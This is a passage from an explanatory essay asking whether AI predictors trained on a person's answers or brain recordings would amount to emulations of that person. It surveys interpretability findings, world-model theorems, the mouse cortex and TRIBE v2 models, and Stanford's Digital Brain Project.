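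### What networks learn about hidden states

If prediction requires inferring a hidden state, a well-trained network should contain an estimate of that state. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They generated strings of symbols from a simple process with three hidden states, then trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol without giving it the states.

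For every string, the researchers calculated the probability an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state given the symbols so far. They then looked for a linear formula that could compute these probabilities from the network's internal activity. Plotted on a triangle, the ideal observer's probabilities form a fractal, and the formula's outputs formed nearly the same pattern. When the researchers shuffled the probabilities among the strings and repeated the analysis, the pattern disappeared.

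In a second process, many different beliefs led to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network kept these beliefs distinct, even though it was trained only to predict that symbol. Distances between its internal states closely matched distances between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (0.31). A predictor of Ana would need the same ability to keep track of a lie she had forgiven.

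Language models also do this with processes that are new to them and appear only in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, strings of 20,000 symbols from 40 processes. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The ideal beliefs could be read from the models' activity with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced this part of the activity with the pattern for an unrelated belief, the predictions became much worse, so the models were using this part to predict.

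Balcells and colleagues tested only processes that the models could predict well. The models' predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 symbols to settle, though each process had only a few hidden states. Even then, Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted only about as well as a method that looks at the last three to five symbols, so its output didn't use all the information it held internally. The interviews in Park and colleagues' study averaged about 6,500 words. A model can learn more from words than from arbitrary symbols, and it already has a great deal of information about people, but a few thousand words probably reveal only a small part of what is particular to Ana.

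An interview also involves two people. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the joint output of two simple simulated agents that respond to each other. The networks represented their estimates of the two agents' states separately, and a linear formula recovered both with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers overwrote the estimate for one agent, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to the correct predictions for that agent's new state.

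Separate estimates take less space than a combined one. For two agents with ten hidden states each, where one agent can send two different signals, a combined estimate takes 199 numbers and separate estimates take 28. This is some reason to expect a model trained on interviews to represent Ana separately from her interviewer. But Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any stream of paired data can be described as two agents responding to each other, so finding two separate parts in a network doesn't prove that two agents produced the data. This kind of editing also didn't work well on some of their other processes.

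These networks contain an observer's estimate, like the estimate of Ana's mood that a predictor would infer from her verdicts. That estimate can be good enough for nearly perfect predictions even if nothing in the network works the way her mood does.

### What coping with change requires

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) contains the closest result to the theorem Wyeth wants. A causal model specifies which things influence which, and how strongly, so it can be used to work out what happens when someone changes one of them. Under the theorem, an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which is Ana in the case of a predictor of Ana.

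The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a predictor bets on whether Ana will give a debtor more time. An experimenter can make her believe that the debtor lied, in which case she says yes with an unknown probability y. The experimenter can also force her answer to be yes. The experimenter forces a yes with probability q and otherwise makes her believe in the lie, and tells the predictor q but not which of the two happened. The overall chance of a yes is

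q + (1 − q)y.

Suppose the experimenter makes Ana believe that the debtor lied, and forces her to say yes with probability q. If she would otherwise say yes with probability y, her overall chance of saying yes is q + (1 − q)y. A perfect predictor switches its bet from no to yes when this chance passes one half, so a switch at q = 4/9 means that y is 10%. If the experimenter instead makes her believe that the debtor was honest and forces a no with probability q, a switch from yes to no at 4/9 means that she would otherwise say yes 90% of the time. Someone who sees only the bets can therefore work out how much Ana's belief about the lie affects her answer, so the predictor must contain that information in some form.

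The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do nearly as well as possible after changes to every variable that affects the outcome, including hidden ones, and after random mixtures of such changes, though it is told which change has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the environment. The latter condition is reasonable for a predictor, since its guess doesn't alter Ana's answer. The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced cases. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible performance, errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing.

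A predictor can fit Ana's 10,000 answers without being able to predict how changes in her mood, health or beliefs would affect them, because nobody made those changes and recorded the results. A predictor that could predict the effects of all those changes would have to contain a causal model of moods, health and beliefs. The theorem requires that model to include neurons only if the changes include changes to neurons.

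Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reach a similar result for agents that act over many steps, such as an assistant working for Ana. If the agent can achieve goals made up of n steps, with a success rate at most a fraction δ below the best possible, its choices reveal the probability P of any event that might follow an action, to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

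"General agents contain world models" proves that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. The bound on the model's error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The model's estimate of that chance is then off by at most 25 percentage points if the agent can handle goals with up to 10 subgoals, and by at most 7.5 if it can handle 100. An agent that pursues only immediate results needn't contain any such model. The proof also assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its environment, but nobody can see the complete state of Ana's mind.

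*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends the approach to hidden states and to agents that do well only on average. Suppose Ana gives a harsh verdict 80% of the time if a visitor has lied to her and 20% of the time if not. A predictor whose internal state is the same in both cases must bet the same way in both, so it will be wrong in one of them. A wrong bet succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%, a loss of 75% of the best possible success rate. If the cases are equally common, the average loss is 37.5%. Any predictor that does better must have an internal state that differs depending on whether the visitor lied.

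Nayebi adds that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish states its tasks never test, so the result doesn't apply if no visitor in the training data lied.

Nayebi also shows that even perfect knowledge of what happens after each action doesn't settle questions about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Ana says yes half the time when tired and half the time when rested. Tiredness might have no effect on her, or it might always reverse the answer she would otherwise have given. The percentages are the same either way. But if she once said yes while tired and her family wants to know whether she would have said yes when rested, she certainly would have in the first case and certainly wouldn't have in the second.

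### Good predictions from a bad model

Experiments on simpler subjects than people show how well a network can predict without the right model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested transformers trained to predict the next direction in taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The data did not include the city's map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

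Both networks' top predictions were legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and the shortest-route network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But two routes that reach the same corner with the same destination should allow the same continuations, and on a test of this the shortest-route network scored 10% and the random-route network 50%. When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with random legal ones, as roadworks might require, the shortest-route network's share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%. The random-route network's share was still 74% with three quarters of the turns replaced, but a map the researchers reconstructed from that network's routes had some streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over others.

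Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-route network and found a good map. They could identify the taxi's position from the network's activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of the intersections. In 200 test scenes, they edited the activity to place the taxi at a different corner. The network chose the right turn for the new corner in 93% of the scenes with the edit and in none without it.

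The network's errors came from misidentifying its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so the representations overlap. When a long trip was still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training, the signal for the true position weakened and another intersection's signal could take over, producing an illegal turn. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, success on a test with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

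Vafa and colleagues were therefore wrong about this network's map, though right that its navigation was unreliable. Their conclusion holds up better for the network trained on shortest routes, where Beckmann and colleagues could identify the position with the same accuracy at only 13% of intersections. The training data seem to have made the biggest difference. Ana's answers to an ordinary, polite questionnaire resemble shortest routes. A predictor might need more varied conversations with her to form a good model of her views, including odd questions, sudden changes of subject and visitors who lie.

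Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have learned to do this easily, but its predicted forces were poor. A search for the formula that best fit these forces gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), depended on a mass, m₁, but not on distance.

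Part of this failure may come from the data. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its mass hardly affects its orbit, so the orbits contain little information about the mass. Ana's recorded answers would likewise contain little information about any part of her character that hardly affected them.

Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. When they trained these networks further to reproduce the board, the reproduced boards often contained errors but frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The networks had recovered enough of the board to find the legal moves. This seems to conflict with the finding of Shai and colleagues, whose network kept distinctions that didn't affect the next symbol. Scale may explain the difference. Shai and colleagues' second process had only 36 belief states, while Othello has an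 enormous number of positions, and Ana is closer to Othello in scale.

### A neuron by other means

Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network to reproduce the output of a detailed simulated neuron from the cortex. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that their network has seven layers and about 9.2 million parameters, and that four layers do nearly as well. It also describes a four-layer version with 2,200 inputs that ignores the shape of the neuron's branches. Nothing in this version's design corresponds to the branches, so it matches the neuron's output by a different mechanism.

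This counts against the idea that a good imitation must be built like the original, even for a single cell. But it also shows that imitation by other means can take a lot of computation. With a separate 9.2-million-parameter network for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, an imitation of Ana's brain would have about 8 × 10¹⁷ parameters, far more than any language model. Neurons of the same type could share a network, which would reduce the parameters but not the computation. Training a predictor only on her answers does not require it to reproduce any of her neurons.

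### Which of Ana's traits would training put into her predictor?

Training puts a trait into a predictor to the extent that the trait improves predictions of the recorded answers. Intention and outcome give different verdicts in 20 of Ana's 10,000 cases. A predictor that judges by outcome and gives each verdict a probability of 95% receives a penalty of about 3.0 when it is wrong and 0.05 when it is right. If Ana sided with intention in 19 of the 20 cases, judging by intention instead would lower the average penalty over all 10,000 cases by only about 0.005. Learning a trait that decided 2,000 of her answers in the same way would lower it a hundred times as much.

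| Ana's trait | Effect on her recorded answers | Would training put it into the predictor? |
|---|---|---|
| Judges theft more harshly than lying | Affects thousands of them | Almost certainly |
| Distrusts a visitor who has lied to her | Appears only if some visitors lied | Only if they did |
| Judges by intention, not outcome | Decides 20 of 10,000 | Possibly, but the pressure is slight |
| Makes characteristic mistakes when thinking for a long time | Almost none | Probably not |
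| Judges differently when feverish | None | No |
| Has neurons connected in a particular way | Only through the traits above | No |

Where the table's answer is no, the predictor would rely on what is true of people in general. It would probably predict that Ana is more irritable when she has a fever, with no information about whether she was an exception.

Ana's data also limit how much a model could learn about her. Ten thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 10,000 bits, and a 6,500-word interview carries about 32,500 bits at five bits per word. Recording even one bit for each of the 100 trillion connections in her brain would take billions of times as many bits as both together. A model that had learned a lot about people in general could make good use of her data, and wouldn't need a record of her connections to predict most of her answers. But if it did contain something like a full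 simulation of a person, most of the details would be guesses about Ana.

Wyeth's claim seems more plausible for a system that spends decades with someone, acts for them in all kinds of circumstances and learns from its mistakes, because it would face far more of the tests that force a predictor to model a person. Even so, the experiments suggest it would learn to estimate whichever states matter to the person's choices, which is an emulation only in a loose sense.

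A predictor might also represent the right trait but fail to use it. Suppose that, after enough odd questions, Ana's predictor did represent her concern with people's intentions. If her family then asked about someone who made forty copies of herself to outvote her neighbours, the predictor might not apply that concern, because nothing in its training would have connected copies with intentions. This would resemble the taxi network's failure on a long trip, when it represented the map well but its own location wrongly.

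## Can brain recordings and recorded answers be combined in one model?

A predictor trained only on Ana's answers has to infer her mood from her verdicts. Two harsh verdicts in a row raise the probability that she is in a strict mood from 50% to about 94%. If a brain scan taken as she sat down could identify her mood correctly 95% of the time, a predictor with the scan could estimate her mood about as reliably before her first answer as it otherwise could after two harsh ones. Several researchers have therefore proposed training a single model on both brain recordings and behaviour, so that the recordings reduce some of the uncertainty that remains when only the answers are used.

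In a simple version, the model receives a question and predicts both Ana's answer and the activity a scanner will record while she considers it. The training penalty is

(penalty for the answer) + λ × (error in the predicted activity),

where λ is a number the researchers choose. The extra term could matter most for traits that seldom affect an answer. Judging by intention decided only 20 of Ana's 10,000 answers, so training on answers alone gives a model little reason to learn it. But if thinking about intentions produces recognisable activity, that activity might appear in thousands of recordings, including those where intention and outcome pointed the same way. The recordings would show that she considered people's intentions, though perhaps not how much weight she gave them.

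All these designs need recordings from a living brain, so suppose that Ana had volunteered for some before she died.

### Guiding a network with brain data

Gwern Branwen made an early case for such designs in 2018. *WBE and DRL* describes approaches between training a network from scratch and copying almost every neuron of a particular brain, and credits an online commentator, starspawn0, with pointing them out. People who discuss artificial brains tend to overlook these approaches and assume a choice between the two extremes. For example, researchers can record where people look while they play a video game and train a network to attend to the same places, so that it doesn't have to learn on its own which parts of the screen matter.

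Branwen also sketches a way to learn from many brains. Researchers would show the same images to a group of people while recording their brains, then repeatedly adjust one network to match each person's activity. The aim is a network that captures what the brains have in common and can adapt quickly to a new person. Branwen suggests using brain activity as the training signal for things people find hard to label, including moral judgments and feelings of fairness.

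This would not by itself produce a record of Ana, because Branwen wants to imitate brains in general, not to upload anyone. Branwen also suspects that a simpler method with far more ordinary data would usually work as well. Language models since 2018 support that suspicion, because they have learned a great deal about people from text alone.

### Neural emulators

Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, proposes a more ambitious version. Researchers divide an animal's brain into parcels, record the activity of each one, and record the animal's behaviour at the same time. If w(t) is the activity of all the parcels at time t and s(t) is what reaches the senses, a network learns two functions, R and E:

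w(t) = R(w(t − 1), s(t − 1))

behaviour at time t = E(w(t))

R does the same job as the rule f in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, but the network learns R from recordings, and no part of the network has to correspond to a neuron or synapse. Mitelut calls the result a neural emulator.

The proposal relies on a conjecture that behaviour depends on which activity occurs in the brain, not on what caused it. Mitelut's evidence comes partly from surgery on awake patients, in whom electrical stimulation can produce emotions, speech or a desire to act. Researchers can also make mice behave as if they had seen something by activating visual neurons with light. Mitelut also suggests that an emulator might have conscious experiences, but a record of judgment doesn't need them.

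These experiments show that a brain state produced by unusual means can have its usual effects, but not that a network can learn from a limited set of recordings which state will come next when Ana thinks about something new.

The size of the parcels matters too. Suppose 4,000 neurons in one parcel are active, with 3,000 pushing Ana towards yes and 1,000 towards no. If the numbers were reversed, the total would be the same, but her answer would probably be different. The model might infer which case applied from what had happened earlier, but that parcel's recording would be the same in both cases. Mitelut expects finer recordings to improve accuracy and doesn't expect present-day functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in the brain, to be enough alone, but sees no barrier in principle to succeeding with enough fMRI data.

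Mitelut argues that laboratories could gather enough data. Recording 128 parcels in each of fifteen rodents 1,000 times a second for two years would yield about 120 trillion measurements, which Mitelut compares with an estimate of the size of GPT-4's training data. But a measurement carries much less information than a word of text, because brain activity changes little from one millisecond to the next and a caged rodent does much the same things every day.

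### Reading off a choice already made

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth proposes starting training with recordings so detailed that the person's next action is almost certain. Wyeth wants to avoid training the model to estimate probabilities, fearing that this could produce a mind cleverer than the person.

But a model with such good data could take a shortcut. Suppose Ana answers by pressing a button, with her right hand for yes and her left for no. Her brain prepares the movement a fraction of a second before she makes it. A model given her brain activity up to the movement could score nearly 100% by detecting which hand was about to move. It would learn nothing about how she reached her answer, and it couldn't predict her answers without a live recording.

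To prevent this, Wyeth suggests ending the recordings earlier and earlier before the press as training goes on. If they stop ten seconds before it, the model has to predict how Ana will finish weighing the question. If they stop an hour before, they may reveal that she is tired or irritable, but she hasn't yet heard the question, so the model must work out her whole response to it. Wyeth hopes a model trained this way will learn to fill in the missing brain activity itself, as an emulation would.

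With older recordings, the model also has to estimate probabilities again, which Wyeth wanted to avoid. When Ana wavers on a question, noise can decide her answer, and a recording from an hour earlier can't show which answer that will be.

Wyeth regards input from the outside world as the largest obstacle. If a visitor speaks to Ana after the recording stops, her answer depends on what the visitor said. Unless the model also receives those words, it has to predict what the visitor says as well as how Ana answers. Training would therefore need a controlled setting where the data include everything that reaches her.

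Wyeth also wants the network to be trained from scratch, because a large pretrained model might already be much more capable than the person and so more dangerous if the other precautions failed. This loses a major advantage of current predictors such as Delphi, which could learn from few moral judgments because they started from a language model. A new network would have to learn language and everything else from one person's recordings. Nobody seems to have tried the proposal on a person or an animal.

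### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

The strongest test of whether models trained on brain recordings can handle new kinds of input used mice. For *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice as they watched videos. The mice could walk on a treadmill, but their heads were fixed.

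The researchers trained the central part of their network, the core, on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight of the mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. Other parts of the network corrected for where a mouse was looking, accounted for its running and pupil size, and converted the core's output into a prediction for each neuron. The researchers then froze the core and fitted only these other parts to four new mice, using 4 to 76 minutes of natural video for each. For comparison, they trained a separate network from scratch on each new mouse.

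They tested both kinds of model on held-out natural videos and on five kinds of image that neither was trained on: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise patterns and fields of moving dots. Neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing, so each model's score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would achieve. A score of 1 means the model predicts the activity as well as that variability allows.

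The models with a shared core did better on every kind of image. On natural videos, they reached a median score of 0.65 for all four mice with less than 30 minutes of data per mouse, while the separate models needed more than an hour. On the striped patches, they passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of natural video, while the separate models again needed more than an hour. So a network trained on several brains can predict a new brain's responses with much less data, even for kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

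Wang and colleagues also ran classic experiments on the model. They measured which pattern orientation each neuron responded to most strongly, first in the living mouse and then in the model. Among the 11% of neurons most selective for orientation, the two estimates typically differed by only 4 degrees.

The model still leaves much of the predictable variation unexplained, however. Squaring a score gives roughly the share it captures, which is 42% for 0.65 and 30% for 0.55. Most neurons showed weak position preferences in response to the dots, so the close match in preferred position (about 2 degrees of the visual field) applies only to the strongly tuned ones. The model covers only parts of the visual system in animals passively watching a screen.

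The new images were also less strange to the mouse's brain than votes for copies would be to Ana's. Striped patches and moving dots are simpler versions of the edges and movement in natural videos, and the mice saw them in the same apparatus. The result is good evidence that a model can recombine familiar elements, but much weaker evidence about how a concept would extend to an unfamiliar case.

Wang and colleagues predicted neurons' activity, not the mice's decisions, so their study doesn't show that recordings improve predictions of choices. *The Enigma Project*, a related effort at Stanford, comes closer to a combined design. It describes networks with about a billion parameters, trained on animals' neural activity, visual input and behaviour together.

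There is some evidence that such models learn about mechanism. For each neuron in one mouse, the network had learned 512 numbers that summarise what the neuron responds to. From these numbers, a simple classifier identified which of 11 cell types the neuron belonged to with 32% accuracy, compared with 9% by chance, although the network had not been given the cells' shapes. In a companion study, the numbers helped predict which neurons had synapses with each other, beyond what the distance between them could explain. Neural activity therefore contains some information about the wiring, though recovering a whole circuit from it would be far harder.

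### Human brains watching films

The nearest human counterpart is Meta's TRIBE v2. Existing AI models first turn video, sound and words into lists of numbers, which TRIBE v2 converts into predicted activity across the brain. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) trained it on fMRI recordings of 25 people who watched videos or listened to speech, then tested it on 695 others.

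The model can predict the average response of a group of people it has never seen. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response, about twice as high as a typical participant's own scan did. This is possible because averaging reduces the noise in single scans. Fitting the model to each new person with at most an hour of that person's data improved its predictions, making them two to four times as accurate as those of a simpler model trained on that person alone.

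TRIBE v2 was trained mostly on films and speech, but it also reproduced well-known results from controlled experiments. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave it flashed images, it predicted activity in the areas that respond to faces, places, bodies and written words. When they gave it sentences about emotional pain and sentences about physical pain, the predicted difference in activity included two regions that real scans had shown. The pain comparison is the closest of these tests to moral judgment, but the researchers checked it against averages over many people, so it doesn't show how one person's response differs from another's.

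*An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that these tests didn't cover the maps of visual position and sound pitch in the cortex, or the selective response to motion in one visual area. These are among the best-established findings in sensory neuroscience.

TRIBE v2 also can't answer questions. d'Ascoli and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't model how the brain produces behaviour. It could predict how Ana's cortex would respond to hearing the question about votes, but not whether she would say yes.

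Another group works in the opposite direction, from biological equations to scans. 张 (2026) reports in *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* that an international team built personal models of 6,986 people aged 18 to 100. Each model divides the brain into 90 connected regions, which average nearly a billion neurons each. The team adjusted each model's parameters until the simulated signals resembled the person's own resting scan, then estimated quantities such as the balance between excitation and inhibition. The models revealed differences between healthy people and people with dementia, but the team has yet to test whether the models can predict how an individual will change over time.

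Nobody seems to have published a model that predicts both a person's brain activity and that person's answers to new moral questions.

### The Stanford Digital Brain Project

Stanford University is planning the largest dataset of this kind through its Digital Brain Project, which it launched on 2 November 2026. The Transmitter reports that the team aims to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it. Private donors are funding the project, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. The Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a separate, similarly named project in partnership with Meta and the Université de Montréal.

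The plan comes to about 140 hours per person. The other figures below come from the recordings used for TRIBE v2.

| Recordings | People | Hours per person |
|---|---|---|
| TRIBE v2, people used for testing | 695 | 1 |
| TRIBE v2, all people used for training | 25 | 18 |
| TRIBE v2, the four people with the most data | 4 | 67 |
| Stanford project, planned | about 100 | about 140 |

This would be an exceptional amount for so many people, but it is less than nine days of a person's waking life. The project also has to divide the time among many topics. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out ten campaigns, each adding a new area of mental life. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. If every volunteer took part equally in all ten, each campaign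 would get about 14 hours per person. Even if one campaign were about moral judgment, it would have time for only about 1,700 questions per person at 30 seconds each.

The team will use two kinds of scanner because each misses something. A powerful fMRI machine can locate activity to within about a millimetre, but it measures the blood's response, which is slow. In TRIBE v2's predictions, the response to an image peaked about five seconds after the image appeared, whereas neurons signal in milliseconds. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains tens of thousands of neurons, and fMRI gives one combined signal for all of them. It doesn't show which synapses are strong or which neuromodulators are present. The other scanner, a wearable helmet, detects the magnetic fields that neurons produce. Chan (2026), in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, reports that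 it is accurate to the millisecond but does not locate the source of a signal well.

The team hopes that a model that has to match both kinds of recording, as well as people's behaviour, will reveal brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can. It calls this the super-resolution hypothesis and suggests the result could rival recordings from inside the brain.

A simplified example shows why this is uncertain. Suppose area A of Ana's brain responds to people's intentions and area B to outcomes. She thinks about either intentions or outcomes first.

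| | Area A, early then late | Area B, early then late | Total for each area | Total at each moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions first | 10, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Outcomes first | 0, then 10 | 10, then 0 | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |

A scanner that measured only the total for each area and another that measured only the total at each moment would give the same readings in both cases. In practice, the helmet also gives some information about location, and fMRI gives some about timing. Different tasks would also activate the areas differently, which would help to separate the two possibilities. Where the recordings don't distinguish them, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Researchers could test the hypothesis by training a model on coarse recordings of an animal and checking its predictions against electrode recordings from the same animal.

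The two scanners also can't record the same moment, because participants use them one after the other. Ana might be undecided about a question in the first session and sure of her answer in the second, but the model would have to treat the two recordings as one response.

The Transmitter reports that questions remain about the project's usefulness and feasibility. As of 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. Neuroscientists also disagree about the whole approach. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton, who worked on the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault about whether models that predict brain activity will also explain it, and whether that requires modelling the body. A family who only wanted Ana's answers could do without an explanation if the predictions were right,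 but they would need some reason to trust the predictions on untested questions, and an explanation could provide one.

### How much recordings narrow the possibilities

Brain recordings rule out some models of a person's judgment, but more than one can still fit. If no scanning session mentioned copies, a brain that made an exception for them could produce the same recordings as one that didn't. To look for such differences, researchers can provoke disagreement among AI models of the brain, an approach the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses in the Zuckerman Institute interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026). For Ana, that would mean choosing questions on which rival models predicted different brain activity, even if they predicted the same answer.

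Finer recordings also help because a model that had learned how Ana's synapses behave would not need to extrapolate much to predict her answer to a question about copies. A model of millimetre-sized patches has only learned how whole patches usually affect one another. The question might produce a pattern across those patches that never occurred in the scanner, and the model's prediction would then be a guess. A model of 90 regions would give an even cruder guess. Scans of a living person are therefore likely to help most with states that last minutes or hours and involve large areas, such as tiredness, and least with the details of an unfamiliar argument.

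TRIBE v2 and the mouse model are predictors because they learn to match recordings without reproducing the mechanism that generated them. Stanford's model would also be a predictor if it worked as planned. Mitelut's "emulators" would be predictors too, unless R captured how the brain's states cause one another.

A model could match both Ana's recordings and her answers without capturing the causes of her judgments, because one part of the network could predict her scans while another, unconnected part predicted her answers. Researchers could look for a connection by stimulating an area of her brain, seeing how her answers changed, and making the equivalent change to the activity inside the model. According to Chan, the Stanford team hopes to predict the effects of disturbing brain activity, though its interest is in treating disease. If the model's answers changed as Ana's did, for many areas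 and many questions, the model would have captured some of the causes of her judgments, and "coarse emulation" would be a fair name for it. If the model's answers didn't change, the scans would have had little to do with how it predicted hers.
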